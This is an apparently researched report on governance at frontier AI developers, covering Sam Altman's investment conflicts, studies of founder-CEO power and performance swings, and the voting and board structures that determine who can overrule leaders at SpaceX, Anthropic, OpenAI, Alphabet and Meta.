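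Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI director until 2023, testified that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also disclosed their interests in Helion and did not vote on the earlier power agreement. She was still uneasy and called the idea "super out of left field" (Local News Matters, 2026). Zilis has four children with Musk, so a reader might discount her criticism of Altman. Her testimony that the two men disclosed their interests and did not vote is more persuasive because it helps Altman's side.

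Altman told the court that he had recused himself "on both sides" of the 2024 agreement and had not signed it. His lawyers called the cross-examination "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations". A Helion spokesperson also said Altman had recused himself, and that he left Helion's board so that the companies could explore working together. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, has continued to support him, calling him "uniquely qualified" to lead the company.

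No court has ruled on whether he handled these conflicts properly. On May 18 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims without ruling on their merits (Fortune, 2026). Musk said he would appeal (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

The House Oversight Committee (2026) had written to Altman ten days before the verdict. It was investigating whether executives use nonprofits' money to inflate the value of companies they own. It asked for all of OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies since 2015 and a briefing on the audit committee by May 22. The committee took its facts about Helion from the *Journal*, so the letter is not independent evidence of them. Ten Republican state attorneys general also asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, to examine OpenAI's documents before any listing. The SEC declined to comment.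 Neither the committee nor the SEC appears to have published any findings by early December 2026.

A prospectus would reveal more, but OpenAI has not published one. It filed a confidential draft in June and now expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026) relays leaked figures from the draft, which show that 45% of OpenAI's first-quarter spending went to related parties. That number is weak evidence about Altman, because it includes payments to suppliers such as Microsoft that also own part of OpenAI.

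Even a public prospectus might leave out most of Altman's portfolio. SEC rules require a company to disclose deals above $120,000 in which an executive has a material interest, and to describe how it reviews them. But neither a seat on the other company's board nor a stake below 10% counts as a material interest by itself. Altman's one-third stake in Helion is clearly above that limit, but his $633 million stake in Stripe is below it because Stripe is worth far more than $6.3 billion.

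### When recusal works

Recusal suits a narrow conflict that everyone can foresee. If a chief executive owns part of the building where the company rents an office, the finance chief can negotiate the lease and the independent directors can approve it. The chief executive loses nothing important by staying out, and the decision doesn't require their expertise.

Altman said his recusal from Helion covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". He was still free to suggest the deal and recommend it to the board, and by his own account he did both in 2022. The directors then made the formal choice about a company he had selected and praised. The experiment with the accident lawsuit suggests that an interested person's bias influences a decision during these early steps.

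Altman took an even larger part in OpenAI's $200 million data deal with Reddit in 2024. When Reddit went public that year, his shares in it were worth more than $600 million. He testified that the deal came out of mediation under the threat of legal action, that the board asked him to take part because he knew the most about it, and that others were in the room. The board kept the final say over the terms. His explanation is reasonable, but it shows how recusal fails when the person with the conflict also knows the most about the deal. The directors could reject the terms he brought them, but they could not easily know whether a tougher negotiator would have got better ones.

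A wide portfolio makes recusal harder. According to Wallstreetcn's summary of the *Journal*'s reporting, at least ten companies in which Altman had invested heavily had partnerships or were in talks with OpenAI. Altman also said that he spends "a huge percentage" of his time securing energy and computing power. To avoid every decision that affects Helion, he would have to stay out of any choice between fusion, gas and solar power, because choosing another source also lowers Helion's prospects. He then could not do much of his job as chief executive. If he recuses himself only from contracts with Helion, he still shapes the strategy that determines whether OpenAI needs Helion.

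The people who take over may not be independent either, because employees who judge an investment for their chief executive know that he can affect their careers. Some at OpenAI reportedly avoided an internal channel about the Helion deal because they feared that their messages could end up in court. Their colleagues raised doubts anyway. But if the frankest sceptics put nothing in writing, directors who later review the file will see a weaker case against the deal than the staff had.

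An internal recusal also doesn't cover what a leader asks of other companies. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, reportedly handled the resulting Helion deal himself, which surprised some of his staff. As an investor negotiating a $40 billion stake in OpenAI, SoftBank had an obvious reason to please OpenAI's chief executive, though it may have liked the Helion investment on its merits. OpenAI's directors would have had no OpenAI contract to review.

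Removing the financial stake doesn't always remove the conflict. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it was backing Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface company that Altman had helped found. He sits on its board but owns no shares, so he has much less to gain than he did from Helion. He may still want a company he helped create to succeed, and as a director he owes it a duty of loyalty. If the two companies disagree about the price of OpenAI's help, he has obligations to both.

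### Whether the investments affected safety

Published accounts of the trial do not connect any of Altman's investments to a safety decision. Helen Toner, a former director who voted to remove him in 2023, did testify that he had not given the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products. She said he told the board that GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023, did not need a review by the safety board OpenAI shared with Microsoft. But commercial pressure and confidence in the product were more likely motives than his investments, and nobody has shown that he stood to gain through another company.

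The two problems may share a cause. According to the *Journal*, some of the directors who removed him also felt they knew too little about his investments to tell how he might benefit from OpenAI's deals. A board that cannot get full information about its chief executive's finances may also have trouble getting full test results. But this concern is about candour, and would apply equally to a chief executive with no investments.

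Demand for electricity is one possible financial link between OpenAI's decisions and Altman's investment in Helion. Larger models and faster growth increase that demand, and so Helion's potential value, while a long pause in training would reduce it. But Altman has publicly backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive to slow the development of more powerful models, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). This is only modest evidence that his energy investments don't drive his decisions, because supporting a slowdown is easier than carrying one out.

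Altman's $258 million stake in Retro Biosciences could distort OpenAI's decisions more directly. Suppose OpenAI's tests show that a new model is unusually good at biology, and the safety team wants to limit those abilities to a few vetted users for six months. Retro, which already has a deal with OpenAI, might benefit from wider or earlier access, and Altman would then benefit too. OpenAI could exempt Retro from the limits, or Altman could find the safety team's evidence less convincing than he would without the stake. Nothing suggests that either has happened.

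Recusal would be hard to apply to a release decision, because a release affects hundreds of companies at once and may involve no new contract with any of them. If Altman did step aside because of his investment in Retro, OpenAI's 2025 safety framework would let him name his replacement, who could well report to him.

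## Do powerful founders make companies better, worse or more extreme?

A chief executive's bias or lack of time does more damage when nobody can overrule them. But a board that can stop a bad decision can also stop a good one, so powerful leaders are not obviously bad for companies. The findings differ by type of power. Large companies run by their founders have on average done at least as well as others, though their results have varied more. Companies whose chief executive takes an unusually large share of the top managers' pay have done somewhat worse.

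### Why one decision-maker means wider swings

Suppose four executives each estimate how many weeks of testing a new model needs, and each estimate is typically eight weeks too high or too low. If one executive decides alone, the decision is typically wrong by eight weeks. If the company uses the average of the four estimates, and their errors are unrelated, the typical error falls to four weeks (8 ÷ √4). The benefit shrinks if the executives think alike. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the typical error is about 6.3 weeks.

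Groups make fewer very good and very bad decisions than individuals do. *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (Adams, Almeida and Ferreira, 2005) tested this idea on 336 of the largest American companies from 1992 to 1999. It classed chief executives as powerful if they had founded the company, were the only manager on the board, or held the top titles without a separate chair or president.

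Founders made the clearest difference. Monthly share returns varied about 22% more at companies run by a founder, after adjustments for size, age, debt, industry and the chief executive's stake. Each of the three kinds of power was also associated with 26% to 40% more variation in return on assets over the years. Companies with powerful chief executives did no worse on average, but they were among both the best and the worst performers.

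The effect depended on how much freedom managers had. In industries where technology, regulation or heavy equipment leaves managers little choice, such as petroleum products, power made almost no difference to the swings. Where managers had more freedom, all three kinds of power affected the swings. Frontier AI developers probably belong in the second group, since their products differ and few rules determine when they must release a model.

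Adams and colleagues found little sign that turbulence creates powerful leaders, as it might if boards handed control to one person in a crisis. Extreme results became more likely after a chief executive became the only manager on the board, but they did not make that change more likely. Founder status hardly ever changes, so for founders the researchers used the number of founders a company had and whether they had died before 1992, both of which affect whether a founder can still be in charge. The estimated effect on share returns grew about fourfold. That supports the direction of the effect but makes its size doubtful, because companies whose founders are dead may be steadier for other reasons.

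Share prices also move for many reasons unrelated to the chief executive. Board Agenda (2021) reports an estimate by Bris and Zargari that chief executives explain only about 2% of the variability in share returns. Chief executives presumably have much more influence over release decisions, since at several AI developers they make those decisions themselves.

### Founders as investors and as managers

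*Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance* (Fahlenbrach, 2009) followed 2,327 large American companies from 1992 to 2002. At some point in that period, 361 of them had a founder as chief executive. An investor who put equal amounts into every founder-led company from July 1993, updating the list once a year, would have earned 8.3% a year more than predicted from company size, market exposure and similar traits. After further adjustments for industry, company age, the chief executive's stake and other differences, the gap was 4.4% a year.

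Founders also invested more. The same company spent about 22% more on research and development and 38% more on buildings and equipment under its founder than under a successor, though the second estimate is only significant at the 10% level. Tobin's Q was 0.32 higher under the founder, or 12.7% of the average Q at founder-led companies. Founders bought more companies in their own industry than other chief executives did, and investors did not react badly to these purchases. There was thus little sign that founders were wasting money on expanding for its own sake.

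The share returns are harder to explain. Anyone can look up whether a founder runs a company, so if founders improve performance, the share price should already reflect it. Fahlenbrach tested several explanations, and none accounted for the difference in returns. For instance, founder-led companies' profits were no higher than those of other companies that had similar profits the year before. The results may partly reflect the period, a long boom that rewarded expansion. An earlier study of 47 founder-led companies between 1980 and 1991 found no overall effect on returns.

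Founders look much worse in a study of day-to-day management. *Are Founder CEOs Good Managers?* (Bennett, Lawrence and Sadun, 2017) used interviews with plant managers at about 13,400 manufacturers in 32 countries, most with 50 to 5,000 workers. Interviewers scored each company from 1 to 5 on 18 practices, such as whether it tracks its performance, sets sensible targets and deals with people who repeatedly miss them. The managers did not know they were being scored, and the interviewers knew nothing about the company's results.

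Companies owned and run by their founders scored 2.52 on average for management practices, against 2.95 for the rest. This was the lowest average of any ownership type, below even that of family companies run by a relative of the founder. Differences in size, age, industry, workers' education and similar factors accounted for about two-thirds of the gap within countries. Founder-led companies were also about 9% less productive, but their weaker management practices explained only about an eighth of that difference.

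The founders may not have known that they had a problem. Plant managers at founder-led companies rated their own company's management more highly than did managers at other companies with the same interview score. Interview scores rose when 167 of the founder-led companies changed to another type of ownership, while ownership changes at other companies made no difference. Scores rose most where the founder remained the main owner but gave the top job to an outside manager, which suggests that the problem was founders running the company rather than owning it.

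Safety testing depends on the kind of routine that Bennett and colleagues measured. Someone has to record which version of a model the engineers tested, compare the results with a threshold set in advance, and follow up when a team misses it. A founder with good judgment about which products to build may still neglect such routines, or override them because they feel like bureaucracy. But this is an inference from data on factories, and a large AI developer may employ enough professional managers to make up for its founder's habits.

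### Whether selection explains the founder results

These two studies probably reach different results largely because they include different kinds of founders. Many founders can keep a factory with 200 workers going for decades. To appear in Fahlenbrach's data, a founder had to build one of the largest listed companies in America and still be in charge of it. The founders of the leading AI developers have done something similar, so the results for large companies may better describe their commercial ability. But growing a company to that size is little evidence that a founder is cautious.

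Popular accounts of founders are even more selective. After the startup investor Paul Graham published an essay in praise of "founder mode", Fortune (2024) recommended learning from "rare founders" such as Steve Jobs, Bill Gates and Jensen Huang. If founder-led companies have more extreme results, the most famous successes will often have founders in charge, as will many of the failures, even if founders do no better on average.

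Fahlenbrach dealt with part of this survivorship problem by counting the losses on companies that collapsed during the study. Stock exchanges delisted the companies of 14 of his 372 founder-CEOs for bankruptcy or breaking listing rules. But his data still left out companies that failed before they grew large. Adams and colleagues chose companies from a 1998 list and looked back to 1992, so all of theirs had survived until 1998. They point out that this should have hidden some of the extra variability, because the most erratic companies were the most likely to drop out. But it would also make the average founder look better, because the failures are missing.

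Founders may also stay longer at companies that are doing well. If boards replace founders at struggling companies, founder-led companies will look successful even if the founders contribute nothing. Fahlenbrach's comparison of the same company under its founder and a successor partly addresses this problem, but it rests on only 123 successions, and their timing was not random. A founder might leave just as rapid growth is ending, in which case the company's value would have fallen even if the founder had stayed.

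As another check, he used two facts to predict whether a founder ran each company: whether it bore a founder's name when it listed, and whether it dated from before 1940. The estimated gain in Tobin's Q was between 0.47 and 1.25, depending on the method, whereas the comparison with successors had given 0.32. All these estimates are positive and significant, so founders probably did raise the value of large American companies in the 1990s. But the largest is about four times the smallest, so no single figure is reliable.

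The evidence that management improved after founders left has a similar weakness, since buyers may pick companies that are easy to improve. Bennett and colleagues found that founder-led companies with low management scores were no more likely than others to change owners, which is somewhat reassuring, but older companies and parts of multinationals were more likely to. They describe their results as correlations.

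### When the chief executive takes a larger share of the pay

A chief executive can be powerful without being a founder. In *The CEO Pay Slice*, Bebchuk, Cremers and Peyer (2010) measured that power by the chief executive's share of the total pay of the company's five best-paid executives. Across 12,011 American company-years from 1993 to 2004, the average share was 35%, with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points.

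A company with that higher share had a Tobin's Q about 0.056 lower the following year, or 0.027 lower with firm fixed effects and further controls. The paper describes these gaps as 5.5% and 2.7%, but for a company with a Q of 2 they would be about 3% and 1%. Return on assets was about half a percentage point lower, compared with an average of 3.7%. Investors also reacted worse to these companies' acquisitions, and their boards were less likely to replace the chief executive after bad results.

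A chief executive's large share of executive pay can be a result of a company's problems rather than a cause, since a weak company might need to pay heavily for one good leader. But Bebchuk and colleagues looked at 1,326 changes of chief executive and found that low-value companies did not give newcomers a significantly larger share than other companies did. They also found that the link between a high share and low value was concentrated at companies whose rules protect managers from shareholders, which is consistent with some chief executives using their power to take more than they were worth. Still, they warn that a high share may be right for a particular company, and that cutting it could do harm.

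Pay is a poor measure of power at some AI developers. Sam Altman's salary is small, so his pay share would probably be among the lowest of any major chief executive, even though few people would consider him a weak one.

The pay measure also complicates the idea that power leads to extreme results. *CEO Centrality* (Bebchuk, Cremers and Peyer, 2007), an earlier version of the paper, reported that companies with a higher pay share had smaller swings in share returns, after setting aside movements in the wider market. It suggested that dominant chief executives might avoid risk because much of their wealth depends on the company. The 2010 version no longer lists this result among its findings.

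Both findings may be right, but about different people. A hired manager in a comfortable position has a lot to lose from a gamble, while a founder may see making bold bets as the main reason to have control. If so, the evidence for more extreme results applies better to founder-led AI developers than to a company such as Google DeepMind, whose founder works under Alphabet's management.

### How power weakens a board from within

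A chief executive can become hard to dismiss without a majority of the votes, because directors retire or resign and the chief executive usually has some say in who replaces them. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) measures co-option as the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office. If a new chief executive inherits a board of nine, co-option is 33% once three of them have been replaced and 67% once six have.

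As co-option rose, dismissal of the chief executive depended less on the company's performance. The chief executive's pay increased without becoming correspondingly more sensitive to performance, and the company invested more. The extra investment may have been good or bad, but the three findings together suggest that co-opted boards resisted the chief executive less.

Most of these new directors can still count as independent, so Coles and colleagues also counted only the independent directors who had joined the board before the chief executive took office. This count was a better predictor of how well a board monitored than the usual count of all independent directors. That result is consistent with Masulis and Zhang's finding that distraction had a weaker effect when the distracted directors were co-opted. A safety committee of four independent directors might therefore be a weaker check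 than it seems if the chief executive helped choose all four.

The measure counts almost every director as co-opted if a founder has been chief executive since the start, because hardly anyone could have joined the board earlier. It also counts the directors elected by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as co-opted, even though the trustees choose them. At a founder-led company, it is more useful to ask who selected each director and who can remove them.

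A chief executive's power over the board may affect the size of swings in a company's performance less than power over other managers does. Adams and colleagues found no link between those swings and the chief executive's involvement in choosing directors. They suggest that boards leave most decisions to management anyway, so the number of senior managers who can argue with the chief executive may matter more.

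### Control without ownership

Dual-class shares can make a founder's control permanent. In a common version, each of the founder's shares carries ten votes and every other share carries one. The founder then has a majority of the votes with just over one-eleventh (9.1%) of the shares, and so can sell nine-tenths of the company and still choose every director.

Bebchuk and Kastiel argue that controllers with such small stakes have poor incentives. Suppose a founder controls an AI developer, owns 9.1% of it, and is considering an early release. The release would cost the company $1 billion in lawsuits but earn the founder $200 million through another business. The founder would bear $91 million of the loss and still gain $109 million overall. A founder who owned 60% would bear $600 million of the loss, and so would wait.

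A larger stake would protect the other shareholders, but not necessarily the public. If the early release causes $5 billion of damage and no court holds the company liable, even a founder who owns the whole company has no financial reason to consider that damage.

Founders usually own less of their company over time, as they sell shares or the company issues new ones, while their votes keep them in charge. Their special knowledge may also go out of date. Both changes would make dual-class shares more harmful as a company ages, and the evidence broadly supports this. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste compared dual-class companies with similar companies with one class of shares. Investors valued the dual-class companies more highly when they listed, but the premium tended to disappear over the following six to nine years. The gap between the controllers'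 votes and their ownership widened as the companies aged.

A founder with an exceptional business can demand more votes than one who badly needs investors, so the quality of the business may explain some or all of the early premium. The later decline is harder to explain this way, although it could also reflect fast-growing companies becoming ordinary ones. Dual-class shares are now common in the technology industry. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who compiles widely used statistics on American listings, found them at nearly half of the technology companies that went public in 2021.

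### The founders' defence

Founders usually defend this control by saying it lets them ignore short-term pressure from the stock market. When Google listed in 2004, its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, told investors that its dual-class structure would make it easier to pursue long-term, innovative projects. Fahlenbrach's finding that companies spend more on research under founders fits this claim, as does the premium that investors pay for young dual-class companies.

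Zheng makes a different case for powerful chief executives. In uncertain times, boards dismissed them less often, and they performed better without being paid more, which would be odd if they were merely exploiting their position. Zheng suggests that secure chief executives share more information with the board and can act more quickly. A low dismissal rate may therefore mean that boards are making a sensible choice rather than failing to monitor.

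Both arguments apply to some extent to safety decisions. A chief executive who fears being fired might hide a worrying test result, while one whose job is secure could bring it to the board. A founder with a majority of the votes could also spend heavily on safety research that will not bring benefits for ten years.

But long-term aims can be unsafe. A founder who believes that the first company to build a much more capable model will dominate the industry for decades has a long-term reason to hurry. Control also protects founders only from their own shareholders, not from competition. A founder who cares more about winning than about this year's profit may feel pressure from rivals' releases more strongly than an ordinary chief executive would.

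### Why wide swings are worse for the public than for investors

Investors have little reason to fear a company with unpredictable results if its average result is good. An investor with equal stakes in 25 such companies, whose results are unrelated, sees returns vary only a fifth as much as those of a single company (1 ÷ √25). Investors also can't lose more than they invested, while a big success can repay their stake many times over.

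The public cannot spread its risk in this way. Suppose each major release has a safety margin, a score for how much more careful the developer was than it needed to be. A serious accident happens if the margin falls below zero. Two companies both have an average margin of 10. At one, a group of executives decides, and the margin has a standard deviation of 4. At the other, a founder decides alone and the margin swings 22% more, the difference that Adams and colleagues found in share returns, so its standard deviation is 4.88. If margins follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the risks are:

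| | Group decides | Founder decides |
|---|---|---|
| Average safety margin | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 4 | 4.88 |
| Chance of an accident per release | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| Chance of at least one accident if five such companies each release a model | 3% | 10% |

A 22% increase in the spread of safety margins more than triples the chance of an accident, because accidents happen in the tail of the distribution. Having five companies raises the risk further, since each release adds another chance of an accident. One founder's caution may give a release a margin of 20, but that doesn't help people harmed by another founder's release with a margin of −1.

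The example assumes that safety margins vary with a founder's power as share returns do. Nobody has shown this, and the smaller swings at companies with a high pay share suggest that some kinds of power might reduce the variation. The example also assumes a bell curve, which real accidents may not follow. It treats the five companies' margins as independent, which is unlikely because developers copy one another's methods and react to one another's releases. It gives extra care no value once the margin is above zero, which is too pessimistic if an unusually careful founder pays for safety methods that every developer then adopts.

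The founder's average margin also need not equal the group's. To bring the risk back down to 0.6%, it would have to be 12.2, or 22% higher than the group's. Some founders may well be that much more careful than the executives who would otherwise decide. But outsiders would have to judge this before the founder gained control, and they could learn very little about it from the share price.

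## Who can overrule the people in charge of AI developers?

A leader can become hard to overrule by holding most of the votes or through the company's charter, which determines which shares elect which directors, who can dismiss the chief executive and who can rewrite those rules. The directors of OpenAI or Anthropic could dismiss a chief executive who insisted on releasing a model against the safety team's advice. SpaceX's directors could not, and Meta's would risk losing their own seats if they did.

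### SpaceX

Elon Musk holds roughly 85% of the votes at SpaceX. The public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each, while Class B shares carry ten. According to SpaceX's prospectus, Class B shareholders also elect a majority of the board on their own, and Musk controls that class. He also chooses the remaining directors as long as he holds a majority of all the votes.

The separate Class B vote could keep a founder in control even after he sold most of his shares. In a hypothetical company with 1,000 shares, 40 of them Class B, a founder who owned only 21 Class B shares would hold 2.1% of the company and 210 of the 1,360 votes, or about 15%. He would still pick most of the directors because he held a majority of the Class B shares.

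Only the Class B shareholders can remove Musk from his posts, so directors who lose confidence in him cannot dismiss him. Most founders with a majority of the votes lack this protection. Their directors can dismiss them, and the founders must then replace the directors to get their jobs back, which takes time and attracts attention.

SpaceX is a "controlled company", Nasdaq's term for one in which a single person or group holds more than half of the votes for directors. Nasdaq doesn't require these companies to have a majority of independent directors, or independent committees for pay and nominations. SpaceX told investors it intended to rely on such exemptions. Nasdaq doesn't require any company to have a safety committee, so the exemptions matter for safety mainly because they may leave the board with fewer directors willing to question Musk.

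A charter can also affect which company gets a founder's next idea. Directors must normally offer their company any business opportunity in its line of business before they take it elsewhere. Texas law, which governs SpaceX, lets a company give up its right to those opportunities. To the extent that SpaceX's charter does so, Musk can put a new AI project into Tesla or a new private company without offering it to SpaceX first, and xAI's safety rules would not bind that project.

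### Anthropic's founders

No single person has a majority of the votes at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before its shares began trading on November 19, describes two special shares. One carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. It belongs to the Founder LLC, whose members are Anthropic's seven co-founders, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela. The other belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust and gives it the right to elect a majority of the board. Neither share has any claim on profits.

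According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the founders control the general vote, which elects three of Anthropic's seven directors, and the trust elects the other four. The company's ordinary voting shares, including those it sold to the public, together have 49.9% of the general vote. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company but have no vote on general matters.

Anthropic justified the arrangement by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to a Reuters report reprinted by Ya Libnan, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). Their control doesn't depend on a large financial stake. Lichtenberg reports that each founder owned about 240 million shares in October, and that 846.8 million shares made up about 5% of the company. On those figures, each founder owned about 1.4% of the company, and all seven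 together owned about 10%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave the group with about 2% of the company and 50.1% of the general vote. A decision that cost Anthropic $1 billion would then cost the seven founders about $20 million between them. That makes both slowing down for safety and making a reckless mistake less expensive for them.

Any four of the seven founders can decide how the founders' combined votes are cast. If no four agree, those votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose three founders back a merger, three oppose it and one abstains. If 60% of the Class A votes favour the merger, 60% of the founders' votes also go to it, and it passes. Other shareholders therefore decide the outcome only when the founders are split. Dario Amodei would have some extra influence in that case, because two charities that own Anthropic shares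 have irrevocably given him their votes, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

The founders' share of the general vote lapses once the LLC has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The ordinary shareholders then get all of that vote. Vonk (2026) notes in *Anthropic goes public* that this could happen in five years or in thirty.

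### What Anthropic's trust can do

The trust's power lies almost entirely in choosing directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that the trust can block important decisions. But Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a right to notice of such decisions rather than a veto.

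Suppose Amodei decided to release a model that the trustees considered dangerous. The trustees could urge the four directors they elect to stop the release or dismiss him. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them, and the founders could not use their majority of the general vote to prevent it. This is a strong power, but finding and appointing new directors could take weeks, and a release may be only days away.

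The trust's majority may also be less secure than it appears. Zinner notes that one of its four seats needs an additional approval. Without it, the trust and the founders would have three directors each. The chief executive's tie-breaking vote, as described by loops, would matter most then. But loops based that description on the charter in force before the listing, and Anthropic's new charter may not include the tie-breaking vote.

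Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. They choose their colleagues and successors by majority vote, after notifying a committee of the board. This makes it hard for executives to fill the trust with allies, although the board chose the first five trustees.

### How others could override the trust

In 2023 Anthropic expected the trustees to make most changes to the trust by agreement with the board or the other shareholders. It also let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent, in case the experiment went wrong. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reports that one threshold in an older charter was 85% of the votes, not counting the trust's own. As late as June 2026, an academic paper described by Fortune (2026) treated the investors' power to end the trust as a key difference between Anthropic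 and OpenAI.

The listing seems to have moved much of this power from investors to insiders. Everyone except the founders now has 49.9% of the general vote together, so investors cannot form even a simple majority against them. But Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders receive special shares that vote on only a few matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described these shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. Rijo reports that employees lose them if they join a rival.

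The trust is therefore better protected than before from investors who want faster profits, but it is less well protected from the executives its directors are meant to oversee. Anthropic published the trust and founder agreements with its October filing, so outsiders can at least examine terms that were secret earlier that month.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's directors can dismiss Sam Altman, who has no block of votes that could protect him. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation and renamed the nonprofit that controlled it the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation received about 26% of the company, but its control does not depend on that stake, because it alone appoints the directors and can remove them at any time.

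The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, agreed on certain conditions not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring. When OpenAI's directors decide a safety or security matter, they must consider only the company's mission of ensuring that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation rather than the company, and it can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own standards. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

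These conditions are stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation's directors. Anthropic's directors may count lost revenue as a reason against delaying a model, but OpenAI's directors are not allowed to when they are deciding a safety matter. However, executives could present a release date as a commercial choice rather than a safety matter, and the stricter duty would then not apply unless a director objected.

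The foundation is also less separate from the company than its legal powers suggest. In late 2025, seven of its eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. To overrule the company then, most of the foundation's directors would have had to overrule a board they sat on. The attorneys general therefore required at least two of the foundation's directors, including the chair of the safety committee, to be outside the company's board within a year.

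OpenAI's structure is unusual because the company must tell public officials about major changes to it. This makes it harder for insiders to loosen the rules quietly, but the rules can still change. A critic quoted in Fortune would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement if its structure made it hard to go public at a good price. OpenAI has not yet gone public, so any such pressure would probably come later.

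### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI unit are parts of much larger companies, so their leaders have bosses. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, answers to Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, answers to Mark Zuckerberg. If Hassabis wanted to hold back a model for six weeks, Pichai could overrule him, and Alphabet's board could overrule Pichai. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for more legal independence from Google, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that the talks had failed.

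The founders of Meta and Alphabet hold shares with ten votes each. According to the companies' 2025 shareholder filings, Mark Zuckerberg held about 61% of Meta's votes, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held just over half of Alphabet's. Neither Page nor Brin has a majority alone, so each needs the support of the other or of many other shareholders to replace the board. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, has few votes, and the board could dismiss him.

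Zuckerberg is both the chief executive and the controlling shareholder, so Meta has one fewer layer of people who could resist him. Wang could object to a release and the directors could support him, but Zuckerberg could replace all of them. Unlike SpaceX's directors, Meta's could at least dismiss their chief executive before he replaced them.

An AI unit isn't necessarily safer when its head answers to more people. A parent company's chief executive may stop a reckless release, or may order one because the company's other products need the model. Alphabet and Meta are ordinary companies rather than public benefit corporations, so their directors can justify a delay only by arguing that it serves shareholders in the long run.

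### The five structures side by side

| Developer | Who elects the board | Who can remove the chief executive | If the leader dies or leaves | Who can change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Musk | Class B shareholders, so in practice Musk | He keeps his votes if he only leaves the job. After his death, control depends on what becomes of his Class B shares | Musk, with directors he elects |
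| Anthropic | The trust elects four directors and the founders three | The board | The other founders keep the special share while at least three remain | The board and shareholders for most rules. Founders and employees together can overrule the trust |
| OpenAI | The foundation | The board, which the foundation can replace | No change in control | The foundation and the company's board, with notice to two attorneys general |
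| Google DeepMind (Alphabet) | Page and Brin, if they agree | Pichai can remove Hassabis, and the board can remove Pichai | A founder's ten-vote shares become one-vote shares at or soon after death | Page and Brin, with directors they elect |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace | He keeps his votes if he only leaves the job. The company's 2012 prospectus warned that he could choose who controls it after his death | Zuckerberg, with directors he elects |

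Public investors cannot decide an election at any of the five developers while the people in control agree with one another. One person controls each of SpaceX and Meta, and two people control Alphabet. At Anthropic and OpenAI, small groups share control, and their members mostly hold it by appointment or agreement rather than through their own shares.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei announced in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Anthropic would use the time to improve its security and its methods for aligning models, or getting them to behave as intended. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale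 research continued. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to research more capable ones.

Amodei presented the training delay as the company's decision, and under its safety policy he and the Responsible Scaling Officer could have made it without the board. The directors could have ordered a delay if Amodei had refused, and they could still order the training to start early. The trustees could not give either order directly, but they could replace the directors they elect.

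Shareholders had little chance of reversing the decision. They cannot outvote the founders, and a lawsuit would probably fail, as the MPower shareholders' lawsuit did. Suppliers have more influence, even though they have no votes. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, so a much longer delay that reduced revenue could make it harder for Anthropic to raise money. Zinner points out that having such rights does not mean any supplier has used them.

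Waiting is expensive for Anthropic. Zinner puts its committed payments for the year after September 30 at $70.7 billion, or about $8.2 billion every six weeks if they are spread evenly. The six-week delay costs far less than that, because the computers can still serve customers and run smaller experiments, but with commitments this large, a long halt could quickly become a financial problem.

The decision fits some parts of the prospectus better than others. According to Vonk, the founders reserved the option in a letter to investors to move more slowly for safety even if rivals gained ground. But Mowshowitz took the October filing to mean that Anthropic would slow the frontier only if the whole industry did. He also noted that the filing describes using AI to speed up AI research as essential to competing with rivals. Delaying the next model unilaterally, and keeping new models out of that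 research for two weeks, went further than he would have expected from his reading.

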